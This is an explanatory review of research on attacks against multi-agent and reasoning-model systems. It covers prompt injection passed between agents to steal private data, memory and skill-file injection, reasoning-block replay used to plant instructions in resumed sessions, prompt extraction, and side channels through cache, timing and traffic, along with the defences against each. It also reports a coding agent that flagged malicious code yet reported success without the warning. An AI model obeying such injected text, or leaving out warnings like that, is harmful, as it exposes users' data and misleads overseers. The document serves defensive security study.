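2. A manager with access to both tables asks which department Mark works in. The database agent reads the public table, and the instruction enters its context.
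3. The database agent follows the instruction and looks up all the social security numbers. The database allows this because the manager has permission. Mark's number is now in the agent's context.
4. The database agent sends the numbers to the orchestrator, along with a statement that someone must email them to a certain address.
5. The orchestrator passes the numbers and the address to the notification agent, which emails them to the attacker.

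The database agent could read the numbers and the notification agent could send email, but neither could do both. This kind of theft requires private data, an attacker's text and a way to send the data out, and the messages between the agents brought all three together.

Naik and colleagues ran this attack 3,000 times on each of five models. They used ten wordings, five everyday questions and three sizes of database, and tested attackers both with and without knowledge of the database's layout. A run counted as a success only if the right numbers reached the right address. The table shows the average number of questions per theft, with ranges covering the three database sizes.

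| Model used for all three agents | Attacker knew the layout | Attacker didn't know the layout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | One theft in 1,500 runs | No thefts |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No thefts | No thefts |

These averages include wordings that rarely worked, so an attacker who knew the best one would need fewer questions. Against GPT-4.1, for example, the most effective wording succeeded about once in 10 to 17 questions, even when the attacker didn't know the layout. Naik and colleagues warn that a success rate of 1 in 500 could expose a company of 100 people within five days. This estimate assumes that each person asks one question a day and that each question is as likely to trigger the attack as those in the test.

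One model can hide an attack from another by rewording it. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt when it filled all three roles. When it was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini filled the other two roles, the attack succeeded about once in 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the attacker's instruction, so Sonnet 4 received a version with no obvious sign of malice. With the roles reversed, the attack failed completely in four of the six test conditions and needed at least 84 questions in the other two. In this system, which model read the attacker's text first mattered more than which model was the orchestrator.

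Naik and colleagues also removed the notification agent and had the attacker try to copy the private numbers into the public table instead. When the user dealt directly with a database agent running on Sonnet 4, this attack never worked. With an orchestrator between them, it worked about once in 78 to 500 questions. GPT-4.1 also became more vulnerable, but Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly less so. Testing a model as a single agent is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a group. The researchers also suggest that Sonnet 4 may have resisted every email attack because it was trained to be wary of suspicious email addresses, since it did less well when the attack didn't involve one.

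### Warnings that don't reach the orchestrator

Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building systems of agents. The attacker controlled a web page that the user's agents visited. The page contained a false error message that made running the attacker's program look like the next step in the user's task. The agent that read the page reported the error, and the orchestrator assigned the supposed fix to an agent that could run code.

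The paper reports average success rates of 45% to 64%, depending on the framework and type of orchestrator, but its rates for individual models average about 49% to 77%. Three injection templates from earlier research almost never worked on the same systems. This comparison shows that a false status report worked much better than those three templates. Triedman and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that theirs is a new kind of attack aimed at the coordination between agents. The attack does exploit that coordination, but it also relies on attacker-written text in material that an agent reads, as indirect prompt injection does.

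Attacks that tried to steal personal details a CrewAI system held about its user succeeded in 3% to 27% of runs when they came from a web page and in 23% to 65% when they came from a file already on the user's computer. The rate within each range depended on the combination of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. These rates were mostly lower than those for attacks that tried to run a malicious program, probably because the theft took more steps.

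In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the attacker's program as malicious and wrote a warning next to the code. But it reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning the warning, and the orchestrator then told the agent to run the program. Training each agent to recognise danger is therefore not enough if the agent leaves the danger out of its report.

### Getting text through the whole chain

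An attacker who wants the developer's instructions from every agent in a chain has a harder task than one who questions a single chatbot. The user's message goes to the first agent, and the user sees only what the last one writes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, divide the problem into three parts:

P(success) = P(reach) × P(leak) × P(survive)

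The attacker's request has to reach the target agent, that agent has to reveal its instructions, and the later agents have to keep the revealed text in their outputs. If each step works 90% of the time, the whole attack works about 73% of the time.

Wang and colleagues addressed the first part by asking each agent to repeat the request in its output, so that the next agent would receive it too. They tested the method on 810 applications generated for the purpose, each with three to six agents. They report average success of 87% for the agents' instructions and 92% for the structure of the system. The measure behind the 87% didn't require a word-for-word match. When the complete original had to appear in the extracted text, the averages were above 60%.

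Lee and Tiwari had used self-copying text the year before to steal data. Their attack needed one agent to read a contaminated document, another to fetch personal records and a third to write code that sent them away. Copying helped when each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, because text that didn't copy itself rarely got past the second agent. When all the agents saw the full history, copying was unnecessary, and in systems with more than three agents it made data theft slightly less successful because each agent had more to do.

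In two studies, the more capable model was not safer. GPT-4o ignored the attack more often than GPT-3.5 in Lee and Tiwari's test, but when it complied, it copied the text and carried out the steps more accurately, so the attack succeeded more often overall. Wang and colleagues extracted more from GPT-4o than from GPT-4o mini. Naik and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, so a model's size doesn't reliably predict how it will respond.

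### What agents tell each other without an attack

Agents also pass on private details that the next agent doesn't need. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured this in 1,000 invented tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task came with 29 private details but required only three. To book an appointment, for example, an agent needs the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. Five models did each task once as a single agent and once as a pair in which a coordinator delegated work to the other agent.

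The final answer disclosed an unnecessary detail in 43.2% of the single-agent runs and 27.2% of the paired ones, so dividing the work made the answers more private. But the messages between the two agents contained such details in 68.8% of runs, ranging from 28.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% with Mistral Large. In 41.7% of runs, such details appeared in the internal messages or shared memory but not in the final answer, so a company that checked only the answers would have missed them.

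Most of this is excessive sharing within one system, and the information doesn't necessarily leave that system. But the sharing increases what an attacker could steal. If the booking agent's context contains a diagnosis, an attacker who gets an instruction into that context can ask for the diagnosis.

El Yagoubi and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that attacks push leakage well above its normal level. Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack, 70.6% with a weak attack and 66.3% with a strong one. Their overall attack success rate of 79.9% counts a leak through any channel during an attack, so it includes leaks that would probably have happened anyway.

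### Instructions in memory and skill files

A memory entry can affect many tasks, while a message between agents usually affects one. Software can't put every old entry into the context, so an attacker who influences which entries are selected can keep an instruction in use.

Lee and Tiwari showed that instructions can pass from one agent to another in a simulated town of 10 to 50 agents, all running on GPT-4o and talking in pairs. Each agent had its own memory. The software retrieved the three entries that scored highest for importance, relevance and how recently the agent had last used them. A language model rated importance from 1 to 10. The attackers added a line to their text asking the rating model for the top score. GPT-4o's average rating rose from 1.94 to 10, and GPT-3.5's from 1.00 to 9.84.

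The software retrieved the entry because of its high rating, and each retrieval marked it as recently used, which made the next retrieval more likely. The text reached all the agents after about five turns in a town of ten and about eleven turns in a town of fifty. Without the added line, it disappeared after three turns. The researchers made it easier for the text to spread by overriding the agents' original instructions and starting with one agent that already carried it. They measured how far the text spread and didn't use it to steal anything from the agents' memories.

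Skill files are a more direct way to inject instructions. A skill file contains written instructions, and sometimes programs, that an agent loads for a particular kind of job, such as preparing slides. Because a skill file is supposed to contain commands, a harmful one is harder to recognise there than in a web page, where a command may look out of place. If someone installs a stranger's skill file, their agent may load the harmful command every time that kind of job comes up. Schmotz and colleagues examined this risk in *Skill-Inject* (2026), and the tests of resumed sessions use an instruction adapted from their work.

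### Planted instructions in resumed sessions

A long agent session can be expensive to repeat, so people may prefer to load one that someone else has published, including its encrypted reasoning blocks, and continue from the end. Panfilov and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit this while providers still accepted reasoning blocks from other conversations.

An attacker can't forge a reasoning block, but can get a genuine one by giving a model an instruction and letting it reason about how to comply. The attacker can then insert that block into a session for someone else to resume.

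In one demonstration, the researchers had o4-mini reason about an instruction to upload presentation files to an outside address, supposedly as a backup. They moved the block containing this reasoning to a conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a script that would add a closing slide to a presentation. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a script that added the slide and also uploaded the file to the attacker's address, although the visible conversation contained no request for an upload.

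The other demonstration used a published research session in which Claude Opus 4.7 was working in Claude Code. The researchers had Haiku 4.5 reason about an instruction to keep a log of the research methods and upload it after every change, then inserted Haiku's reasoning block near the end of the session. When they continued the session as a victim would, Opus 4.7 kept the log and uploaded it after every change. A company that resumed such a session could leak unpublished research.

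Both demonstrations were proofs of concept. Panfilov and colleagues don't report a success rate or the number of attempts. They also don't compare the blocks with the same instructions in visible text, so the demonstrations don't establish whether a model is more likely to follow an instruction that appears in its own reasoning. That is plausible, and they argue in their blog post that the model treats the block as a highly trusted directive. They also cite Khalil and colleagues' *Hidden in Thought* (2026) on a related danger, in which an attacker inserts compliant thoughts into an otherwise malicious conversation.

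The presentation attack hid its instruction from plain text but not its effects, although the paper describes it as leaving nothing in plain text for a monitor to catch. The upload was in the script that GPT-5.6 Sol gave the user, and someone who read the code before running it could have found it. The log uploads would have been network requests, which security software can record. A hidden instruction is harder to detect when it changes a judgement, such as which supplier to recommend, because the model doesn't need to take any unusual action.

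### Has this happened outside the laboratory?

None of these studies reports a real victim of an instruction passed between models. Lee and Tiwari planted their text in documents inside a simulation, and Triedman and colleagues attacked only systems they ran themselves. Wang and colleagues report success against three applications on Coze, a commercial platform, but they had recruited experts to build them. They also attacked ten existing CrewAI applications, which they ran on their own machines. Most of the experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so their success rates may not hold for newer ones. The resumed-session demonstrations used more recent models, but providers have since blocked that attack.

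Some of the conditions for an attack exist in practice. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 public sessions, which show that developers share logs with their reasoning blocks intact. The researchers searched those blocks for private information but report no search for planted instructions, so their scan can't show whether anyone had already tried such an attack.

An organisation might also fail to recognise such an attack afterwards. In the social security example, the email log would show a message from the company's own notification agent, sent on the orchestrator's instructions while an authorised manager was using the system. To find the cause, an investigator would need the database field that the first agent read and the messages between the agents.

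## What can leak through length, timing and shared caches?

In most of the attacks described so far, a model writes hidden text somewhere the attacker can read it, such as a reply, an email or a web address. An attacker can also infer hidden text from side channels, such as the length of a reasoning block or the delay before a reply. A filter on the model's answers can miss this kind of theft because the answers may contain nothing secret. Encryption doesn't necessarily prevent it either, since common methods hide the words but leave the length visible:

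size of encrypted text = size of original text + a constant

### Reading a secret from the length of the reasoning

Besides his replay experiments, Matthew Green tested this kind of leak in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. A model's developer instructions contained a secret byte (eight bits) and an order never to reveal it. Playing the attacker, Green asked the model about one bit at a time, telling it to do something easy if the bit was 0 and to compute a long checksum if it was 1. The visible answer was the same either way, so the model could comply without showing the user the secret.

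The checksum required much more reasoning, which increased the size of the encrypted reasoning block, the number of reasoning tokens the API reported, and the time before the reply. An attacker with API access can observe all three. Someone using a chat website may not see the block or the token count, but can still time the reply.

Green recovered the byte in 80 trials, ten for each bit. He shows the results as charts and doesn't report how often a single trial gave the wrong bit. But even unreliable readings are useful if the attacker repeats them. Suppose one trial misreads a bit 20% of the time, and the attacker goes with the majority of nine trials. If the trials are independent, the chances of error are:

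P(majority of nine is wrong) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9, ≈ 0.02

P(at least one of eight bits is wrong) ≈ 1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.15

With one trial per bit, the byte would contain an error 83% of the time. The trials may not be independent. A busy server could slow several replies in a row, and a model that always reads the wrong bit will give the same wrong result however often the attacker repeats the trial.

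Long secrets take many more requests. At six bits per character, a random 16-character code has 96 bits. Nine trials per bit would take 864 requests, and the recovered code would still contain an error about 85% of the time. With 21 trials per bit, the risk of an error falls to about 9%, but the attacker needs about 2,000 requests. The method therefore suits a PIN or a yes-or-no fact better than a page of instructions.

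Green notes that this leak comes from the amount of work the model does, so better encryption wouldn't fix it. Padding every block to the same size would hide one of the three signals, but the provider would also have to conceal the token count and delay the quick replies. Green suggests having the model check whether a request is allowed before it reasons about the secret, but he points out that this check often requires reasoning too.

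The token count can also help an attacker who wants the reasoning itself. In *EchoCoT*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked models between tool calls, when the reasoning trace is still in the context. They had the model copy its trace into a tool they controlled, compared the copy's length with the reported token count, and asked again if it was too short. In the main test, on three open models where they could check the results, 31% to 66% of the copies were within 10% of the original's length and had at least 90% of the tokens matching. They extracted 33,463 tokens from Gemini 2.5, against a reported count of 32,948. The attack doesn't move a block to another conversation, so context binding alone wouldn't stop it. Withholding the count and the reasoning summary didn't fully prevent it either, and without the count customers would lose a way to check their bills.

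### Clues in ordinary answers

A model can leak a secret through its answers to ordinary requests. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a random number to protect. All eight refused every direct request for it. The researchers then gave the models ordinary, unrelated tasks and trained decoders, mostly small language models, to guess the number from the answers. They could make training examples by giving the same public models numbers they already knew.

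The decoders recovered every two-digit number in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but there are only 100 such numbers and the researchers drew 1,000 examples, so a decoder had probably seen each one in training. The four-digit result is stronger, because the decoders recovered 82% of those numbers from Opus 4.6, while guessing would succeed once in 10,000 attempts. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing measurable about numbers of four or more digits.

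Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak to suppression, in which a model avoids writing the value it has to protect. If it stops using the digit 7 where it normally would, a decoder can learn to notice its absence. Detailed secrecy instructions made the leak worse. Accuracy per digit on Opus 4.6 was 5% with a one-line order, no better than guessing, but 64% with a long policy. A long warning can make a model less likely to reveal its instructions when asked, so adding one may reduce direct leaks but increase indirect ones.

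The attack works only if the attacker knows how many digits the secret has and the instructions specify which value to protect. The reported rates are the best from many combinations of task and decoder. The researchers found no comparable leak when the instructions only required the model to be discreet, but such instructions give the model less guidance about what to withhold.

Serpa and colleagues found a simpler clue in refusals. They asked MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, to repeat lists of short strings. It often refused when a list contained a three-character piece of its secret code, and complied otherwise. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved similarly, but Gemini 3.8 Flash didn't. The researchers already knew the code and tested only one piece of it. They showed that refusals carry information, but they didn't recover a whole code this way.

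### What a fast reply reveals about other people's prompts

Prompt caching creates a side channel between customers. A model computes a set of numbers, called the key-value or KV cache, for each token it processes. A token's numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two requests begin with the same text, the provider can store the numbers for that opening and reuse them. The online shop sends the same long developer instructions with every customer's question, so caching makes its replies start sooner and cost less to produce. A request that differs in its first word gets no benefit, even if the rest is identical.

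If unrelated customers share a cache, a fast reply can reveal that someone else has recently sent a text with the same opening. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024. They used one account as the victim and another as the attacker:

1. The victim's account sent a text of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times.
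2. The attacker's account sent a text with the same first 95% and measured the time until the first token of the reply.
3. For comparison, they also measured the time for new random texts, which nobody could have sent before.
4. They collected 250 times of each kind and tested whether the first kind was faster by more than chance could explain. Their threshold allowed a false alarm about once in 100 million tests.

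They found caching at eight providers. At seven of these, unrelated customers shared a cache: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, which matched the companies' documentation.

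At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues reported the results, and OpenAI stopped the cache sharing before the paper came out. According to *Isonomy* (2026), providers have since restricted sharing to a single account, such as an organisation or project.

The attacker in this test needs an account and a way to time replies, and can learn only whether a guess is right. The guess has to be long, because the timing difference became hard to detect as the text or the matching part got shorter. Gu and colleagues couldn't recover an unknown prompt one token at a time, because they couldn't reliably detect a single extra matching token or easily repeat a measurement. Each guess entered the cache, so the next fast reply might only reflect the attacker's own request.

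A separate cache for each user would end the leak between users. Gu and colleagues expect this to preserve much of the benefit of caching, since different users rarely send prompts with the same long opening. A provider can also delay cached replies so that they take as long as uncached ones. The provider would still save computation, but its customers would lose the extra speed.

### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

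Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, recovered whole prompts from a shared cache by watching the order of replies instead of their speed. They attacked SGLang, a program for running language models on a server. When several requests are waiting, SGLang can first serve the request whose opening has the longest match in the cache, which saves computation.

Suppose the attacker knows that another user's message begins "My account number". The attacker uses a language model on their own computer to generate likely next tokens, then sends a request for each, surrounded by filler requests that keep the server busy. If the victim's next token was "is", the request containing it matches more of the cached message than the other guesses do, so its reply arrives first. The attacker adds "is" to the known text and repeats.

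The table shows results for three collections of prompts, with and without knowledge of the template, which is the fixed text around the user's words. The request counts exclude the fillers.

| Kind of prompt | Fully recovered without the template | Average requests | User's part fully recovered with the template | Average requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forms with blanks to fill in | 56 of 180 | 4,843 | 170 of 180 | 3,115 |
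| A role for the model, then a question | 120 of 153 | 1,502 | 151 of 153 | 1,234 |
| An instruction, then a text | 899 of 1,000 | 2,183 | 997 of 1,000 | 948 |

Wu and colleagues report a 95% success rate for attackers without the template, but this includes partial recoveries, and only 81% of the prompts were recovered in full. Some secrets took far fewer requests than average. For example, an attacker who knew the template of a prompt asking for a diet and exercise plan needed 60 requests to learn the user's gender, age, weight and height.

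All these tests ran on the researchers' own server with one graphics processor, and the table comes from tests with only one other user. In a separate simulation, the attack recovered less of each prompt when there were more than 200 users, because their requests pushed the victim's text out of memory. A large cloud service has many servers, so the attacker's guess may reach one that never processed the victim's prompt. These differences help explain why Gu and colleagues failed on live services, and they make the attack a greater concern for a company that runs its own shared server.

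Wu and colleagues suggest that the server ignore matches that are only one token longer. The attacker would then have to guess several tokens at once, while the server would keep most of its speed. They did not test this. Limiting the number of requests per user would also slow the attack, but could inconvenience heavy users.

### When many customers share one account

Restricting a cache to one account protects customers only if each has their own account. Relays and resellers send many people's requests through shared accounts, so the provider may treat those people as one customer. Fahey (2026) raised this concern about OpenRouter in *CacheProbe*, and *Isonomy* says that users of relays and resellers still share a cache. *Isonomy* adds that someone who steals an API key can use the cache to learn about the owner's prompts, as well as run up a bill.

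An attacker may not need to measure response times, because some providers report how many input tokens came from the cache. *KeyPooling* (2026), a study of relays, uses this count as its main evidence. The count avoids the uncertainty of timing over a network.

A provider or relay can separate its users by adding a label, called a salt, to each cache entry, so that only requests with the same label can reuse it. The smaller the group sharing each label, the less computing the cache saves. *Isonomy* proposes keeping one cache for everyone and controlling when the first token appears, to hide matches with entries from outside a user's group. The provider would also have to leave those matches out of the token count it reports.

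### Whisper Leak: inferring the topic from encrypted traffic

Someone who only watches the victim's network connection, such as an internet provider, a government or a person on the same café Wi-Fi, can also learn something about the conversation. The connection is encrypted, but chat services usually stream a reply in many small messages as the model writes it, and the observer can record the size and timing of each message. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used these sizes to work out the length of each token and partly reconstruct replies.

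In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tried to identify only the topic. They chose the legality of money laundering and used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about it. They sent each version 100 times to 28 models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from message sizes and timing, and tested them on versions of the question that weren't in the training data.

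The researchers scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 100% when a classifier ranks every conversation on the topic above all the others. The paper's text reports scores above 98% against 17 models, but its table shows only 13 at 98% or more and 17 at 97% or more. The attack did worst against Amazon's two Nova models and Microsoft's Phi-3.5, with scores of 71% to 78%, and scored 82% to 84% against Google's Gemini models. Message size was usually more informative than timing.

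A real observer would be looking for a rare topic among many other conversations. McDonald and Bar Or estimate that if one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, an observer could find 20% of those conversations on 17 of the models without any false alarms. This estimate is uncertain because the test seems to have been small. The percentages in their table are consistent with a test of only about 2,300 unrelated conversations. One false alarm in that test would correspond to about four in every 10,000 conversations, of which only one would be about money laundering. For four of the models, trying to find half of the target conversations lowered the share of correct alarms from 100% to 10.5%, which is what one false alarm would produce. A larger test might well have found some false alarms at the 20% level too.

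McDonald and Bar Or urge caution about these projections, though they expect attackers with more data to do better. They tested one topic and only single questions, and an observer would need to train a classifier for each topic and model. The attack reveals a probable topic but none of the words, so it is most useful for choosing whom to investigate further.

They tested three countermeasures on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect:

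| Countermeasure | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random-length text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data, and the timing stays visible |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | The reply appears in bursts |
| Insert fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

Sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. OpenAI and Microsoft have adopted the random-length text, and McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining leak is probably too small to be a practical risk with current methods. A service could also send the whole reply at once, which would expose only its total size and delay, but the user couldn't start reading until the reply was complete.

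## Which defences work, and what does each leave open?

The 2026 replay attack worked because the server accepted a reasoning block outside its original conversation, a weaker model could read the block, and an attacker could get that model to write it out. A provider's software can control the first two by applying the same rules every time about where a block works and which models receive it. The third depends on the model's training, so defences against it are less certain.

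These are the main defences against replay:

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open | Ordinary use it hinders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie the block to an account | Strangers decoding blocks from published logs, or planting blocks in shared sessions | Attackers replaying their own blocks | Passing a session to someone at another organisation |
| Tie the block to everything before it | Moving a block into a conversation with different instructions | Asking for the reasoning at the end of the original conversation | Editing or shortening a conversation |
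| Tie the block to a model | Using a weaker model as a decoder | Persuading the model that wrote the block | Switching models halfway through a task |
| Keep the reasoning on the server | Copying blocks into logs or other conversations | Persuading the model on a later turn | Resuming work after the provider has deleted its copy |
| Retire old keys | Decoding blocks from old logs | Decoding recent blocks | Resuming old work with its reasoning |
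| Delete the reasoning after each turn | Replaying reasoning from earlier turns | Extracting reasoning during the current turn | Long tasks that build on earlier reasoning |

### Tying a block to everything before it

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length, called its hash. Changing one letter of the text changes the hash, and there is no known practical way to find two texts with the same one. Panfilov and colleagues propose that providers include the user, the conversation and a hash of the preceding history in what a block's tag protects. A server can do this with a hash chain, in which each hash also covers the one before it:

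h₀ = H(U)

aᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

(cᵢ, tᵢ) = Encrypt(K, nᵢ, aᵢ, mᵢ)

bᵢ = (nᵢ, cᵢ, tᵢ)

hᵢ = H(aᵢ, bᵢ)

H is the hash function, U identifies the account, and i is the block's number in the conversation. The visible text added since the previous block is xᵢ, so x₁ includes the developer instructions and tool descriptions. As before, K is the provider's key, mᵢ is the reasoning trace, nᵢ is the nonce, aᵢ is the associated data, cᵢ is the encrypted trace and tᵢ is the tag. The client receives, stores and returns the block bᵢ, and hᵢ is the hash of the whole conversation up to and including that block. The server recalculates hᵢ from each request, so it doesn't have to store the hash or trust a copy from the client.

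Suppose an attacker asks a strong model three questions and receives b₁, b₂ and b₃. They copy b₂ into a new conversation that asks the model to write out its earlier reasoning. The server calculates the associated data from h₀ and the new text, rather than from h₁ and x₂. The result differs from a₂, so the tag doesn't match and decryption fails.

The attacker then resends the entire original conversation unaltered. The server computes the same a₁, a₂ and a₃, all three tags match, and the traces enter the model's context. The server has to allow this because an honest client's fourth request looks the same. The chain confines the attacker to the original conversation, but no hash covers what comes after the last block, so the attacker can ask for the reasoning in the fourth message.

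Because the chain starts with U, a stranger who copies the conversation from a published log fails at the first block. Without U, a complete copy would pass in any account. Adding a conversation identifier wouldn't help much in a stateless API, because the client would have to send it and an attacker could copy it with everything else.

The chain would also have stopped the two demonstrations of planted instructions, in which researchers moved a block into a session that hadn't produced it. An attacker could still publish a genuine session that contains a harmful instruction, but would have to leave the text that prompted the reasoning visible.

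A user can still branch a conversation by returning to the second answer and asking a different third question, because nothing before block b₁ or b₂ has changed. Combining blocks from two branches fails.

### What an unchangeable history costs

Legitimate software often changes earlier text. For example, the online shop's software might put the current time in the developer instructions with every request. Under the conversation check that Anthropic has introduced, this invalidates every reasoning block in the conversation, because the instructions come before all of them. Adding a tool halfway through has the same effect. Deleting a reminder that the software inserted a turn earlier invalidates the blocks that came after the reminder. A linked picture can also cause a mismatch if it changes while the link stays the same, because the server compares the picture, not its address.

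The check also makes it harder to shorten a conversation. Software commonly summarises the oldest turns and keeps the recent ones word for word. The check then fails because the recent blocks follow a summary instead of the original text. Anthropic recommends replacing the whole conversation with a summary and keeping no old blocks. It claims this performs about as well as more elaborate methods for most work, but gives no figures. A developer can also let Anthropic's server do the shortening, because the server checks the conversation as the client sent it.

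For most other changes, developers can leave the earlier text alone and add a message where the new instruction or tool takes effect. They can also remove the oldest reasoning blocks. In the chain above, removing b₁ would invalidate b₂ and b₃, but Anthropic checks the visible text separately and each block records only the one before it, so a client can remove b₁ and keep the rest. If the client removes b₂, b₃ stops working.

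When a block fails, the developer can choose to receive an error or have the server drop that block and all later ones. Dropping them is safe because the model never receives the reasoning, but it may have to redo that reasoning. Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase output tokens, which the customer pays for.

### Why a server can't simply refuse used blocks

A server could try to prevent replay by accepting each block only once. This would break ordinary conversations in a stateless API, because the client resends the earlier blocks on every turn. The second request contains b₁, and the third contains b₁ again along with b₂, so the server would reject b₁ in the third request. If every turn of a ten-turn conversation produces one block, the client sends 45 blocks in total:

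0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45

Only nine of those 45 blocks are new, so the rule would reject the other 36. It would also reject requests that the client retries after a network failure. The server would have to record which blocks it had accepted, although it could store their hashes, which take up much less space than the traces.

Panfilov and colleagues suggest a narrower measure, having the provider flag accounts that submit the same block in unrelated sessions in quick succession. This would help against attacks that need many attempts, such as those on OpenAI's traces, but less against the attack through Haiku 4.5. It would also flag some honest users, for instance those testing several continuations of the same conversation.

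### Which accounts and models can open a block

Tying reasoning blocks to accounts protects people who have published their logs. Anthropic adds that it hinders distillers who collect transcripts in one account and move them to another after Anthropic bans the first. If a request includes reasoning from an unlinked account, the server drops that reasoning and continues with the request.

Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation, so colleagues can pass sessions to one another. Someone who steals one employee's API key could therefore replay a colleague's blocks. The account check also can't separate people who share an account through a relay or reseller. OpenRouter tells developers that enforcement of the conversation check through its service depends on the company that runs the model.

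Under the strictest rule, which Panfilov and colleagues suggest as one option, a model would reject any reasoning block that a different model wrote. This would stop an attacker from using a weaker model as the decoder, but customers would lose the reasoning whenever they upgraded. Anthropic's mostly one-way rules are a compromise. On Anthropic's own API, a conversation keeps its reasoning when it moves up from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.1 and loses it when it moves down from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5.

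Customers can be switched to another model without choosing to be. When Fable 5.1 refuses a request, a developer's software can retry it automatically on Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Those models can't read Fable's reasoning, so they have to plan the task again. Anthropic says this can make the first turn after the switch slower and more expensive.

A one-way rule is safe only if the model that reads a block is at least as hard to persuade as the one that wrote it. Anthropic allows Haiku 5.5, its newest small model, to read blocks from Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. This may be harmless if Haiku 5.5 is much better than Haiku 4.5 at refusing to copy its reasoning. If it isn't, an attacker could use it to decode those older models' blocks.

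OpenAI's rule has a larger gap. According to OpenAI, a model can reuse reasoning only from its own family, and the server leaves out anything incompatible. This is stricter than in July, when Panfilov and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 models could read GPT-5's reasoning blocks. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna count as one family and can still reuse each other's reasoning. In the July attack, Luna was the decoder and Sol was the strongest model it decoded, so the family rule alone wouldn't have protected Sol.

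### Storing, expiring and deleting reasoning

A provider can store the trace and give the client a random identifier instead of a block. A published log would then contain only the identifier. The server must still check that the identifier belongs to the account sending the request, or a stranger could use it just as they used the block.

Server-side storage prevents an attacker from carrying the reasoning trace elsewhere, but the model still receives the trace on later turns, and an attacker can ask for it then. Panfilov and colleagues claim that this defence rules out both replay and extraction, but they acknowledge the limit when they conclude that encrypted reasoning is only "semi-hidden" unless the model can resist every attempt to extract it.

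Storage also makes the customer depend on the provider's copy. OpenAI offers stored responses, and a client can continue from one by sending its identifier. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains that the API doesn't return encrypted reasoning for these responses. They say they therefore can't move a conversation to another project or resume it after 30 days.

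Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe a similar option, which the company began testing on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's server stores the conversation, so each request contains only the new messages. The stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. Storing the conversation on the server makes replies start sooner in an active session, but the client still needs its own copy for someone who returns the next day.

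Customers with zero data retention have a stronger objection, since they want to avoid server-side storage. That objection matters less for Anthropic's most capable models, because Fable 5.1 and 5.2 require 30 days of data retention unless Anthropic expressly agrees otherwise. Storage would still cost money.

Retiring keys protects blocks that people have already published, but the server must stop both encrypting and decrypting with the old key. Suppose a provider starts a new key every 30 days and keeps each old one for another 30. A block would then work for 30 to 60 days, depending on when in the key's life the server made it. A log more than 60 days old would be safe from replay, even if an attacker had a perfect decoder. The user could still continue an old conversation from its visible text, but without the earlier reasoning.

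Panfilov and colleagues also propose that providers cancel individual blocks when they detect an attack. Honest users would hardly notice, but one successful replay before detection is enough to expose a password. Cancellation might be more useful to someone who realises they have published a log and asks the provider to cancel its blocks before anyone decodes them.

The most thorough option is to delete the reasoning at the end of each turn and never send it to the client. Panfilov and colleagues note that several providers support this. A model that calls tools still needs its reasoning until it has finished the answer, so the provider has to store it until then. On a long task, the model may also have to redo work from earlier turns.

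Removing old reasoning from a model's context is not enough if clients can still send it back. Anthropic removes earlier turns' reasoning from the context of Haiku 4.5, yet this model decoded Claude's traces. Panfilov and colleagues found that models of its generation accepted a reasoning block in the current turn, so an attacker could put an old block there.

### Do the published changes explain why the attack stopped?

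Panfilov and colleagues report that their attacks no longer work against any of the three providers. They describe the main fix as hashing information about the session into each block, so that the block works only in the conversation and for the model that produced it. The providers' documentation only partly matches this description. Anthropic documents a conversation check but lets some models read blocks from other models, and OpenAI documents a rule based on model families. For Google, the evidence of a fix is the researchers' report that the attack stopped working.

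Anthropic's published rules don't fully explain the result either. The attack had stopped working before the company began enforcing the conversation check on new accounts. Anthropic also confirms that its account check covers only blocks from its newest models. Under these rules, a stranger could still copy an Opus 4.8 block from an old public log and send it to Haiku 5.5 from their own account.

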